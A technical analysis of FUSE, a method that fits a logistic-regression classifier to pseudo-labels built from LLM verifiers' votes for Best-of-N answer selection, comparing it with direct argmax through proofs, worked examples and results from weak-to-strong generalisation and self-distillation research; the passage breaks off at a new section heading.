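People usually fit a classifier to label new items. Here, every answer we might return already has a pseudo-label, so we could just return the answer with the highest one. What a fitted classifier could add is therefore less obvious than usual, but some algebra narrows down the possibilities.

### The two rules

Direct argmax has two steps:

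1. Compute a pseudo-label p̂_i for every answer i.
2. Return the answer with the largest p̂_i, breaking ties at random.

FUSE starts the same way but puts a classifier between the pseudo-labels and the choice:

1. Compute a pseudo-label p̂_i for every answer i from the verifiers' thresholded votes.
2. Take a family of classifiers f_θ that turn an answer's verifier scores V_i into a number between 0 and 1. Lee and colleagues use logistic regression, so θ consists of one weight per verifier and an intercept.
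3. Choose the θ that maximises Σ_i (2p̂_i − 1) × ŷ_θ(V_i), where ŷ_θ is +1 if the classifier accepts the answer and −1 if it rejects it.
4. Return the answer with the largest f_θ(V_i).

If p̂ is accurate, the sum in step 3 is the expected number of answers the classifier labels correctly minus the expected number it labels incorrectly. The true label y and the prediction ŷ are each +1 or −1, so y × ŷ is +1 for a right prediction and −1 for a wrong one. We don't know y, so the sum uses its expected value, 2p̂ − 1, instead. Accepting an answer with a pseudo-label of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the sum, while accepting one with 0.55 adds 0.1. The sum measures accuracy over all N answers, whereas selection accuracy depends only on the answer ranked first.

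In an appendix, Lee and colleagues describe direct argmax as a natural rule with no parameters. They give three possible advantages of fitting another predictor: it can act as regularisation, encode useful inductive biases, and use auxiliary covariates that were not available in the pseudo-labelling step. They add that these reasons are "not fully explored in the present text", and none of their experiments uses auxiliary covariates.

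The two rules can differ in selection accuracy only because of questions where one selects a correct answer and the other selects an incorrect one.

### When nothing can beat direct argmax

Suppose that p̂_i is the true probability that answer i is correct, given everything a selection rule knows about the answers. Any rule, however complicated, uses this information to return answer i with some probability q_i. Its chance of returning a correct answer is

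Σ_i q_i × p̂_i

which is a weighted average of the pseudo-labels and can't exceed the largest of them. Direct argmax achieves the largest, so no rule with the same information can do better. *Analysis and Optimization of Loss Functions for Multiclass, Top-k, and Multilabel Classification* (2016) uses the same argument for a classifier that may name k classes: naming the k most probable ones minimises the error, and it doesn't matter how the classifier breaks ties.

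If every pseudo-label p̂_i for a question is within ε of the true probability, the answer chosen by direct argmax is at most 2ε less likely to be correct than the best answer. The gap can reach 2ε because the estimate may be ε too high for the chosen answer and ε too low for the best one. Many errors have no effect because they don't change which answer ranks first.

FUSE's pseudo-labels only approximate the true probabilities, and the errors described in the previous section can cause a wrong answer to rank first. The pseudo-labels also omit any information in the original scores that the votes don't capture. Fitting a classifier could help only if it corrects some of these errors or uses some of the missing information.

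### Why rescaling the pseudo-labels has no effect

If the fitted score is a strictly increasing function of p̂, both rules return the same answer. For example, moving pseudo-labels of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 halfway towards one half gives 0.7, 0.6 and 0.35, and the first answer still has the highest score. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that Best-of-N depends only on the ranks of the scores, so no such rescaling can affect its accuracy. *Ranking the best instances* notes that the whole ROC curve also depends only on these ranks.

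Better calibration alone is therefore not a reason to fit a classifier. Pseudo-labels that count shared evidence twice may be far too extreme, but pulling them all towards one half by the same rule does not change which answer is chosen. To change the choice, the classifier must move some answers more than others with similar pseudo-labels, so that their order changes.

The difference between level and order can be large in practice. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings overall but only 0.27 within a prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts. Returning the top-scored response captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random pick.

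### Why an unrestricted classifier adds nothing

Each term in FUSE's objective involves a single answer. The term is largest when ŷ has the same sign as 2p̂ − 1, which means the classifier accepts the answer if its pseudo-label is above one half and rejects it if the pseudo-label is below. A classifier flexible enough to do this for every answer maximises the whole sum, but its outputs are then the pseudo-labels rounded to yes or no, and they add no information about the answers.

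The sum also changes only when a prediction flips, so its gradient with respect to θ is zero almost everywhere. Gradient-based fitting needs a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. The choice of surrogate determines how an unrestricted classifier orders the answers.

| What the fit optimises for each answer | Best score f without restrictions | Order among answers with p̂ above ½ |
|---|---|---|
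| FUSE's objective, (2p̂ − 1) × ŷ | Any value on the same side of ½ as p̂ | Undetermined |
| A smoothed version, (2p̂ − 1) × (2f − 1) | 1 if p̂ is above ½, 0 if below | All tied |
| Logistic loss on rounded labels, weighted by the distance of p̂ from ½ | Approaches 1 or 0 | All tied in the limit |
| Cross-entropy with p̂ as the target | p̂ | Same as direct argmax |

An unrestricted classifier either selects the answer with the highest estimated correctness, as direct selection does, or loses the ranking among the best answers. To improve systematically on direct selection, a classifier must either be unable to fit every pseudo-label or use information that the pseudo-labels lack.

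The log-odds of Weaver's pseudo-labels are a weighted sum of the votes plus a constant, which is the form of a logistic regression. A logistic regression fitted to the same votes by cross-entropy without a penalty would therefore reproduce every pseudo-label and return the same answer as direct argmax. This argument does not apply to FUSE's classifier, because an average of triplet probabilities does not generally have this form and the classifier takes the original scores rather than the votes.

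### What the objective leaves open

Restricting the classifier does not by itself settle which answer comes first. Suppose two verifiers score three answers as follows.

| Answer | Verifier 1 | Verifier 2 | Pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

A classifier that uses only verifier 1 and accepts scores above 0.5 accepts A and B and rejects C. Its objective value is 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.8, the highest possible. A classifier that uses only verifier 2 with the same cut-off also reaches 1.8, so the two are tied on the objective. However, the first returns A and the second returns B. If the pseudo-labels are accurate, choosing B instead of A lowers the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 60%.

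If one answer has the highest score from every verifier, any logistic regression with positive weights ranks it first. If every verifier is also better than random, no other answer has a higher pseudo-label, so the two rules can differ only in how they break a tie.

The problem is worst when every pseudo-label is below one half. The objective is then largest when the classifier rejects every answer, however it ranks them. This can easily happen on hard questions. Take the three verifiers from the previous section, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and a question on which 2% of the answers are correct. An answer that all three accept has a pseudo-label of only 0.39. Direct argmax still works well here. With 100 answers, the pool contains at least one such answer 86% of the time, and returning one is right 39% of the time, compared with 2% for a random pick. But a classifier that rejects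 everything maximises FUSE's objective even if it ranks the answers in reverse or gives them all the same low score. If the scores are all the same, choosing at random among the tied answers achieves only Pass@1.

The ranking on such a question depends on the surrogate loss and any penalty on the weights. With cross-entropy and p̂ as the target, the fit uses the difference between 0.39 and 0.01, so answers with better votes tend to rank higher. If the labels are rounded, every answer is labelled "wrong". If the fit then penalises the verifiers' weights but not the intercept, it keeps improving as the weights shrink towards zero and the intercept falls without limit. In the limit all the answers tie, but in practice the ranking depends on the tiny weights that remain when the software stops.

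Lee and colleagues do not state which surrogate or penalty they used to fit θ. They mention replacing the sign function with a smooth curve only for choosing the verifiers' thresholds, and the default settings of the Python library scikit-learn only for a baseline trained on true labels. In the preprint, they promise to release the experimental pipeline later, which should settle the question. Until then, the written description of FUSE does not fully determine which answer FUSE returns.

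Pooling questions reduces the problem. In its batched mode, FUSE stacks the scores for several questions, fits one classifier to all of them, and returns the top answer to each question. If some questions are easier, some of their answers will have pseudo-labels above one half, so a classifier that rejects everything no longer maximises the objective. The same weights then rank the answers to the hard questions, which helps if the verifiers' reliability on the easier questions carries over to the hard ones.

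### Ties among votes and how raw scores break them

With m binary votes, a pseudo-label can take at most 2^m values, which is 128 for the seven verifiers on Humanity's Last Exam and 512 for the nine on the olympiad problems. The effective number may be much smaller. If all nine verifiers had the same error rates, the pseudo-label would depend only on the number of acceptances and could take just ten values. The olympiad verifiers were similar in accuracy, so small errors in their estimated error rates may decide the order of answers with the same number of acceptances.

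Ties at the top matter most when only some of the tied answers are correct. Suppose now that 5% of the answers to a question are correct and the same three verifiers judge 100 of them. On average, all three accept about three answers, each with a 62% chance of being correct. Direct argmax picks one of these at random. A rule that could identify the correct ones would do considerably better.

The original scores may contain the missing detail. In an example prompt from Lee and colleagues, the verifier scores an answer from 0 to 5. Nine verifiers with six levels each allow about 10 million combinations, compared with 512 for yes-or-no votes. But the benefit depends on the verifiers. For the 8B Llama model's answers, all the verifiers were reward models with continuous scores. For the 70B model's answers, eight were judges that answered only yes or no, so their original scores add nothing to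 their votes.

Ties can be common when a single judge scores the responses. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three language-model judges score about four responses per prompt in several scoring formats. With yes-or-no verdicts, the top score was tied on 77–78% of prompts. With scores from 0 to 100, it was tied on 40–47%, because the judges used only a few of the values and tended to give multiples of five. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge also scored from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and two thirds of pairs of responses to the same prompt tied.

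When a judge's most probable scores for two responses tie, its probabilities over all possible scores often still favour the better response. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared using the most probable score with averaging all possible scores weighted by their probabilities. On a nine-point scale, the most probable scores tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. On these tied pairs, the average favoured the better response 72% and 69% of the time respectively, compared with 50% by chance.

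*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports a similar result for one pair of attempts at a task, which the judge scored 100 times on a five-point scale. The most probable scores tied 88 times. Averaging removed all the ties and put the correct attempt first 69 times, or 77 times with a twenty-point scale. Landesberg instead asked the judge to compare two responses directly. On pairs that had tied even though their reference ratings differed, the judge chose correctly 78.5% of the time.

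These methods all get more detail from the judge itself. FUSE's classifier has to learn to break ties from pseudo-labels that don't distinguish the tied answers, since two answers with the same votes have the same p̂. Logistic regression breaks these ties by extrapolating. If answers above a verifier's threshold have higher pseudo-labels than answers below it, the fitted weight tends to be positive, and a score far above the threshold then raises the classifier's output more than a score just above it.

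### When the extrapolation fails

The verifier with low, middle and top score bins from the first section shows how this can go wrong. Suppose we threshold its scores so that it accepts the middle and top bins, and the pseudo-labels are exactly right on average, at 0.68 for accepted answers and 0.13 for rejected ones. Direct argmax then returns a random accepted answer whenever there is one. Any logistic regression that maximises FUSE's objective must separate the low bin from the other two, so its weight on the score is positive and it selects the answer with the highest score.

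We can compare the original verifier with one whose top bin has more correct answers. To construct the second verifier, we swap some incorrect answers in the top bin with the same number of correct answers in the middle bin. This keeps the size of each bin and the overall share of accepted answers that are correct the same.

| Share of top-bin answers that are correct | Direct argmax, N = 100 | Fitted classifier, N = 100 |
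|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (original verifier) | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| 5/6 | 0.68 | 0.83 |

The votes and pseudo-labels are the same in both rows. FUSE's objective is also the same, because FUSE assigns the middle and top bins the same p̂ whatever their true precision. Nothing in the fitting step can show whether using the raw scores will raise accuracy by 15 points or lower it by 33.

This doesn't contradict the proof that direct argmax is the best possible rule when the pseudo-labels are true probabilities. That proof covers only rules that use the same information, and the classifier here also has the raw scores. A better rule exists with this extra information, but minimizing the training objective may not produce it. In the original example, the best rule would prefer the middle bin to the top one and rank the low bin last, but no logistic regression on this single score can do both.

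Gui and colleagues provide some evidence on how often precision falls at the top of the scale. They tested reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt from each of four language models. Selecting the top-scoring response rarely backfired, and did so only in code generation. This suggests that raw scores from a single reward model are usually safe in pools of that size, though not necessarily in larger ones. The result may not apply to FUSE, which combines many verifiers using weights fitted to pseudo-labels that may be wrong.

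### Fitting and ranking the same answers

FUSE fits its classifier to the same answers that it then ranks. This setting is transductive, meaning that the aim is to label a known set of items, not future ones. Poor generalisation, one of the usual worries about overfitting, is less important here because the classifier only ranks answers it was fitted to. But the classifier can still fit errors in the pseudo-labels. If a wrong answer has a pseudo-label that is much too high, fitting can adjust the weights to match it, and the classifier can then rank that answer first.

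Cross-fitting is a standard way to prevent this. It splits the answers into random groups, or folds, and scores each fold with a classifier fitted to the other folds, so an answer's own pseudo-label can't directly influence its score. Lee and colleagues argue that the usual reason for avoiding such leakage is weaker when the aim is to label answers already in the sample. Cross-fitting also did not reliably improve selection accuracy for the pool sizes they studied, so FUSE leaves it out by default.

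There are several possible reasons for this. Splitting 50 or 100 answers leaves even fewer for each estimate. Each fold also has its own classifier, so choosing one answer overall means comparing scores from different fits. A strictly increasing rescaling of the scores can change the winner unless it applies to every answer, and here it may apply to only one fold. Cross-fitting also can't remove an error that recurs in every fold. If several judges favour long answers, the pseudo-labels will be too high for long answers in every fold, and a classifier fitted to one fold will also overrate long answers in another.

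The finding on cross-fitting compares two ways of fitting a classifier, so it does not estimate how either would perform against direct argmax.

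## Regularisation: when fitting averages out errors in the pseudo-labels

Among a hundred noisy pseudo-labels, the highest is usually high partly because the answer is good and partly because the estimate is too high. Regularisation limits the predictor, through a penalty on its weights or a small number of parameters, so that it can't fit every pseudo-label closely and doesn't reproduce all of their error. Lee and colleagues list this first among their reasons for fitting a classifier. How much it helps depends on whether the errors differ from answer to answer or affect many answers in the same way.

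### The winner's curse

In an auction, the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, which economists call the winner's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that any choice based on estimates has the same problem. If we take the option with the highest estimate, its true value will on average be lower than that estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate is then 0.85 on average, and it would be 2.04 with 30 such options and 2.51 with 100.

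Disappointment alone does not mean the choice was bad. In this example all three options are equally good, so it doesn't matter which one we take. Smith and Winkler also changed the example so that the true values differ. The original article understated the disappointment because of a simulation error, so the figures here come from their 2007 correction.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
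|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Errors reduce selection accuracy when they rank a worse answer first, which happens mostly when the differences between the true values are small compared with the errors.

Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy is to pull each estimate towards the value we expected before seeing it. If all the estimates are equally reliable, this rescales them all equally and leaves the choice unchanged, but it can change the choice if some are noisier than others. Suppose the answers in a pool have true chances of being correct with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Answer A has a pseudo-label of 0.80 with a typical error of 0.2, and answer B has one of 0.70 with a typical error of 0.05. The Bayesian estimates are 0.56 for A and 0.66 for B, so B is the better choice. A fitted predictor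 can also reorder the answers, because it pulls each pseudo-label towards the value suggested by the other answers' scores and pseudo-labels.

### How a small fit pools evidence

If we fit the pseudo-labels by ordinary least squares, each answer's fitted value is a weighted sum of all the pseudo-labels. The weight on the answer's own pseudo-label is called that answer's leverage. The leverages add up to the number of parameters, so with five parameters and 100 answers the average leverage is 0.05. If one pseudo-label is 0.1 too high, the fitted value of that answer typically rises by only 0.005.

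We can work out what this is worth in a simple case. Suppose the true chances of 100 answers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each pseudo-label is the true chance plus an independent normal error of the same size. If we return the answer with the highest score, its true chance exceeds that of a random pick by

gain = 2.51 × 0.1 × r

on average, where r is the correlation between the scores and the true chances, and 2.51 is the expected maximum of 100 standard normal draws.

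With perfect knowledge, r is 1 and the gain is 0.25. For direct argmax, half the variance of the pseudo-labels is error, so r is √0.5 = 0.71 and the gain is 0.18. The winning pseudo-label is 0.35 above average, twice the actual gain, so half of its apparent lead is error. A correctly specified fit with five parameters keeps all the true variation and only 5% of the error variance, so r is 1/√1.05 = 0.98 and the gain is about 0.245. If a random pick is right 50% of the time, direct argmax is right 68% of the time and the fitted predictor 74.5%.

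This calculation assumes that the true chances are an exact linear function of the scores the fit uses, and that the errors are unrelated to those scores and to each other. It also gives every answer the average leverage, although answers with extreme scores have more, and the answer ranked first is usually one of them. If the scores are normally distributed, its leverage is about 0.10. However, some of the error in the fit moves all the estimates up or down together, or stretches the whole scale, without changing the order of the answers. Allowing for both effects gives a gain of about 0.247. Leverage would matter more if one answer had a very unusual combination of scores, because the fit would largely copy that answer's pseudo-label, including its error.

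A fit can also capture only a share s of the variance in the true chances, in which case r becomes s / √(s + 0.05). r falls to 0.71, the value for direct argmax, when s is about 0.55. The next table shows the same calculation for smaller and larger errors, and adds a fit with 34 parameters, one for each of 33 verifiers plus an intercept.

| Standard deviation of the errors | Gain, direct argmax | Gain, 5 parameters | Gain, 34 parameters | Share s at which 5 parameters only match direct argmax |
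|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.224 | 0.249 | 0.241 | 0.81 |
| 0.10 | 0.177 | 0.245 | 0.217 | 0.55 |
| 0.20 | 0.112 | 0.229 | 0.163 | 0.32 |

The break-even share is slightly above the share of the pseudo-labels' variance that is real (0.80, 0.50 and 0.20 in the three rows). So fitting can help most when the pseudo-labels are poor, provided their errors are independent.

### Errors that many answers share

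Most errors in FUSE's pseudo-labels are probably not independent. Answers with the same votes share a pseudo-label, so a mistake in the estimated error rates affects them all equally. For the seven verifiers on Humanity's Last Exam, the pseudo-labels of all 50 answers to a question depend on just 15 estimates: a sensitivity and a specificity for each verifier, and the share of correct answers.

If FUSE overestimates one verifier's accuracy, every answer that verifier accepts gets too high a pseudo-label. A classifier fitted to predict these pseudo-labels from the votes then gives that verifier too much weight. Fitting on more answers only makes the classifier reproduce the mistake more precisely. In the earlier example, where two of the three verifiers shared some of their mistakes, an answer that only the best verifier accepted had a pseudo-label of 0.10 instead of 0.77. A logistic regression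 on the three votes reproduces the 0.10 exactly.

Fitting also doesn't remove the distortion from averaging over triplets. In the example with one excellent verifier and eight weak ones, averaging ranked the worse answer, B, first. A logistic regression fitted to these pseudo-labels by cross-entropy, using the nine votes and a large pool of answers, still ranks B first.

The calculation for 100 answers changes if part of the error variance comes from shared errors that are a linear function of the scores, because the fit reproduces those errors in full. Here the total size of the errors stays at 0.1, and the shared errors are unrelated to the true chances.

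| Share of the error variance that the fit reproduces | Gain, 5 parameters | Share s at which the fit only matches direct argmax |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| Half | 0.203 | 0.82 |
| Nine tenths | 0.182 | 0.97 |
| All | 0.177 | 1.00 |

When 90% of the error is shared, a perfectly specified fit gains half a percentage point over direct argmax, but a fit that misses more than 3% of the true variation loses this advantage.

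Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a general version for students trained on labels from several weak supervisors. (In this literature, the student is the fitted predictor, and the supervisor or teacher is the source of its labels.) For an unpenalised least-squares student with unlimited data, the reduction in mean squared error is

‖part of the labels' error that the student can't express‖² − ‖part of the truth that the student can't express‖².

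The student reproduces in full any supervisor error it can represent. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the student can represent the largest errors.

FUSE's classifier uses the original scores, so it can average out some of the error that comes from turning scores into votes. An answer just above a verifier's threshold and one just below it get different votes and pseudo-labels, even if they are almost equally likely to be correct. A smooth function of the scores gives them similar values. This helps only if the probability of being correct rises steadily with the score, and it doesn't correct a verifier's overall weight.

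Lee and colleagues do not report how many of FUSE's errors are shared and how many are independent. They found that cross-fitting brought no reliable improvement, which is consistent with mostly shared errors but also with independent errors and low leverage.

### What a penalty does with 33 verifiers and 100 answers

With 34 parameters and 100 answers, the average leverage is 0.34, so about a third of even the independent error remains in the fitted values. An L2 penalty reduces this share by adding λ times the sum of the squared weights to the quantity that the fit minimises. A larger weight then lowers the total only if it improves the fit to the pseudo-labels by more than it adds to the penalty.

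The effect is easiest to describe for least squares. We can split the verifiers' scores into uncorrelated directions, each a weighted combination of all the verifiers. If the scores have variance d along a direction, the penalty multiplies that direction's fitted coefficient by d / (d + λ), where λ is the penalty strength per answer. Suppose we standardise 33 verifiers to have variance 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.3. One direction, the average of all the verifiers, has variance 10.6. The other 32 are contrasts between verifiers and have variance 0.7 each. With λ = 5, the fit keeps 68% of the average's coefficient but only 12% of each contrast's. The effective number of parameters, which is the sum of these shares plus one for the intercept, falls from 34 to about 5.6, so the penalised fit is about as stable as an unpenalised fit with five or six parameters.

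In this example, the penalty moves the ranking towards that of the naive ensemble. This is a sensible default when the verifiers are about equally good. But if one verifier is much better than the others, the penalty mostly removes the contrasts that would show it. The penalty also does little about shared mistakes. When verifiers make the same mistakes, their scores rise and fall together, so the mistakes lie along a high-variance direction, where the penalty shrinks least.

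The effect of the penalty also depends on the scale of each verifier's scores. A reward model whose scores all lie between 0.48 and 0.52 needs a weight 25 times as large as one whose scores range from 0 to 1 to have the same influence, so the penalty shrinks that weight much more. Lee and colleagues rescale scores to lie between −1 and 1, which helps, although one outlying score can still compress the rest into a narrow range.

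If the fit uses pseudo-labels rounded to yes or no, 33 scores may well be enough to separate the two groups perfectly. If they do, the weights of a logistic regression without a penalty grow without limit. With a very weak penalty, the fit approaches the rule with the widest margin between the groups. That rule depends only on the answers closest to the boundary, whereas selection depends on the answers furthest above it.

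Pooling questions changes most of this. With 500 questions, 100 answers to each and 34 parameters, the average leverage of an answer is 0.0007, so each pseudo-label barely affects the prediction for its own answer, and a penalty of fixed total strength has almost no effect. The estimated error rates also become more precise. In the earlier example, estimating the covariance between two weak verifiers to within a tenth of its value took about 15,500 answers, or 155 questions at 100 answers per question.

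FUSE's batched mode estimates the error rates once from the stacked scores, so any remaining error is the same for every question. One could instead estimate the error rates separately for each question and fit a single classifier to all the pseudo-labels. The sampling errors would then differ between questions, and averaging over 500 questions would make this noise about 22 times smaller. Direct argmax within one question can't average out errors this way. Fitting would still not remove mistakes that recur on every question, and the classifier would have to use the same weights for all questions.

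### When a student corrects its teacher

There is good evidence from other settings that students can be more accurate than the labels they learn from. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) call this pseudolabel correction in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their explanation considers items that share a true label, some of which have wrong pseudo-labels. If a student gives similar items the same label and is right about the correctly labelled ones, it will also be right about wrongly labelled items nearby. To reproduce the wrong pseudo-labels, it would have to get some of their correctly labelled neighbours wrong, which would worsen its fit.

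The theorem needs a condition called expansion. It applies to every sufficiently large group of correctly labelled items for which some student labels each item correctly and gives all its neighbours the same label. The share of wrongly labelled items that have a neighbour in the group must be more than c times the group's share of the correctly labelled items. For example, if c is 0.85 and the group contains 90% of the correctly labelled items, more than 76% of the wrongly labelled items must have a neighbour in it.

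Let e be the share of items on which the student disagrees with the pseudo-labels, and ν the share at which it gives some neighbour a different label. If α is below one half and e and ν are small enough, then

student's true error ≤ e + α × (1 − 3c/2) + ν × 2α / (1 − 2α).

Without expansion, the best bound on the student's error is e + α, which never guarantees an improvement over the teacher. If expansion holds and ν is close to zero, the student is guaranteed to be more accurate than its teacher whenever e is less than 1.5cα.

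Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews. Their teacher was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if less often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into vectors. They used paraphrases as neighbours. The table gives the results for reviews that the rule had labelled, with the student's errors taken from the worst of five training runs.

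| True label | Measured expansion c | Teacher's error α | Student's disagreement e | Bound on the student's error | Student's actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

In line with the bounds, the student corrected most of the teacher's errors on negative reviews but made no net reduction in errors on positive ones. This evidence comes from one small task. The search for the least expanding group was also heuristic, so the true c could be lower.

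The same paper describes a student that learns nothing because it matches every pseudo-label, including the wrong ones. Its only inputs are word counts, and it can match the labels by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. FUSE's classifier is closer to this student than to the one that uses SentenceBERT, because its inputs are the same verifier scores that produced the pseudo-labels. Answers with similar scores mostly have the same votes, and hence the same errors, so a wrongly labelled answer may have few correctly labelled neighbours except near a threshold.

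The theorem also requires that fewer than half of the correct answers have wrong pseudo-labels. On a hard question where every pseudo-label is below one half, rounding labels every correct answer as incorrect. α is then 1 for the correct answers, so the theorem does not apply to them.

### Self-distillation

A student model sometimes improves on its teacher even though both are the same kind of model. In self-distillation, researchers train a model, then retrain it using its own predictions as labels. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, show that for regression with an L2 penalty, each round multiplies the prediction along every direction by a factor of the form d / (d + λ), so the weaker directions, those with small d, shrink fastest.

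If we hold λ at 5 in the example with 33 verifiers, a second round of fitting cuts the share kept from 68% to 46% for the average and from 12% to 1.5% for each contrast. (In the analysis by Mobahi and colleagues, λ changes between rounds.) After enough rounds, only the direction in which the verifiers vary most together would matter.

Refitting a model to its own predictions for a few rounds can remove noise, but more rounds remove the signal too. When Mobahi and colleagues repeatedly fitted smooth curves in this way, starting from 11 noisy points from a sine wave, the fit improved at first, then became too flat, and finally collapsed to zero. Image classifiers trained on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets showed a similar rise and fall in test accuracy. If the model fits its labels exactly, the next round uses the same labels and changes nothing.

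Like FUSE, this procedure refits to the same items, so the argument doesn't require fresh data, but it does depend on the kind of error in the labels. The original labels in these experiments were true values, with independent noise added in the sine example. FUSE starts from estimates whose errors vary with the verifiers' scores, and a penalty can't separate such errors from signal.

### Theories of weak-to-strong generalisation

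Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that a GPT-4-level student, fine-tuned on labels from a GPT-2-level teacher, could recover a substantial part of the performance gap between them. According to Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, most theoretical explanations since then rely on the student having some advantage over its teacher, such as richer features, a heavier regularisation penalty, or training that stops before the student has learned the teacher's errors.

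The gains can be large. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study networks in which width determines strength. For one type of target, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, but they identify conditions under which the student does not improve. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse a nonlinear image network that learns from a linear one. With plenty of data, the student corrects labels early in training but can lose the benefit if training continues. With little data, it may overfit harmfully. FUSE's logistic regression is a much weaker student than these, with one weight per verifier and no pretrained knowledge of the question.

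Zeinalpour and Najafi ask whether a student can outperform its teacher without any of these advantages. Their student uses the same linear model as the teacher, with no penalty, and trains until it fits its labels exactly. It still outperforms the teacher when there are enough pseudo-labels to preserve the signal but not so many that they pass on the teacher's noise. This range lies below the number of parameters, because a linear student with more pseudo-labels than parameters recovers its linear teacher. FUSE exceeds this limit, with 100 answers for at most 34 parameters, or 50 answers for eight or ten, and pooling takes it further above the limit.

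In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) relate the student's expected gain over the teacher to how far their predictions differ. They find a gain more likely when the student approximates the teacher's posterior mean, which averages out random variation in the teacher. Pooling questions whose error rates were estimated separately would let FUSE average over several sets of estimates in this way, but a single question provides only one set.

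*Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) cites an earlier result for ridge regression (least squares with an L2 penalty). If the teacher's penalty was already too strong, a student trained only on the teacher's predictions can't improve on the teacher and may do worse. This could matter for FUSE, because averaging over triplets already smooths the pseudo-labels and limits the influence of an excellent verifier. A further penalty would add to that error.

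### Lower average error and better selection

Almost all of these results concern a student's average error over many items, while Best-of-N depends on the single answer ranked first. A student with a 4% error rate can misjudge four of 100 answers, and the answer ranked first may be one of them.

A fit can nearly halve the mean squared error of the pseudo-labels and still select worse than direct argmax. In the earlier calculation with independent errors of size 0.1, if a five-parameter fit captures half of the variance in the true chances, its mean squared error is 0.0055, compared with 0.0100 for the pseudo-labels. By Li and Cai's measure, the student has clearly improved on its teacher. But its gain over a random pick is 0.169, compared with 0.177 for direct argmax. Much of the reduction in squared error comes from pulling extreme values towards the average, which doesn't improve their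 order.

We can't tell from unlabelled answers whether a particular fit has helped unless we assume something about the errors. Dang and colleagues prove this for any teacher and student by comparing two possible worlds. In the first, the truth is the teacher's prediction plus noise, and in the second it is the student's prediction plus noise. The unlabelled data are identical in both, but the teacher is better in the first and the student in the second. Li and Cai give an example with two supervisors in which training on the first supervisor lowers the squared error by 3 in one world and raises it by 1 in the other. They also show that disagreement between supervisors gives no information about the error they have in common.

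FUSE does make such an assumption, triplet independence, which would make the error rates identifiable if it held exactly. But a fit would also need to correct errors that arise when the assumption fails. Both papers show that a modest number of true labels can supply the missing information. In Dang and colleagues' method, a small labelled sample is enough to estimate how much weight to give the teacher's and the student's predictions, without retraining either model.

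## What the form of the classifier adds

Lee and colleagues' second reason for fitting a classifier is its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of relation between scores and correctness that it can express or tends to favour. A logistic regression gives each verifier the same weight for every answer. This restriction can improve on the pseudo-labels if the true probabilities have this form and the pseudo-labels don't.

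### When a weighted vote is exactly right

If the verifiers' binary votes are jointly independent, converting the log-odds from Bayes' rule back into a probability gives

P(correct | votes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w_0 + Σ_i w_i v_i)))

where w_i is the weight derived earlier from verifier i's sensitivity and specificity, and w_0 collects the constants. This is the formula for logistic regression, so under joint independence the family contains the true answer.

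FUSE's averages over triplets generally do not have this form, so the influence of one verifier's vote depends on the other votes. Fitting a logistic regression gives each verifier's vote a fixed weight instead.

For example, suppose that half the answers are correct and four independent verifiers have accuracies of 0.91, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. We average the triplet estimates using the true accuracies, then fit a logistic regression to the averages by cross-entropy on a very large pool of answers, with the four votes as inputs.

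| Answer | True probability | Triplet average | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, accepted only by the best verifier | 0.443 | 0.506 | 0.444 |
| B, accepted only by the other three | 0.557 | 0.494 | 0.556 |

The triplet average wrongly ranks A first, and the fit reverses the order. Answers with these two vote patterns make up only 5.5% of the pool, so their own pseudo-labels barely affect the weights. The fit gives the best verifier 2.60 times the weight of each of the others, close to the exact ratio of 2.73.

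The fit does not always correct the order. It kept the wrong order in the earlier example with one excellent verifier and eight weak ones. The correction also depends on the loss. A classifier that exactly maximises FUSE's objective on these four votes must accept A, because 0.506 is above one half, and reject B, so it still ranks A first.

### Naive Bayes and logistic regression

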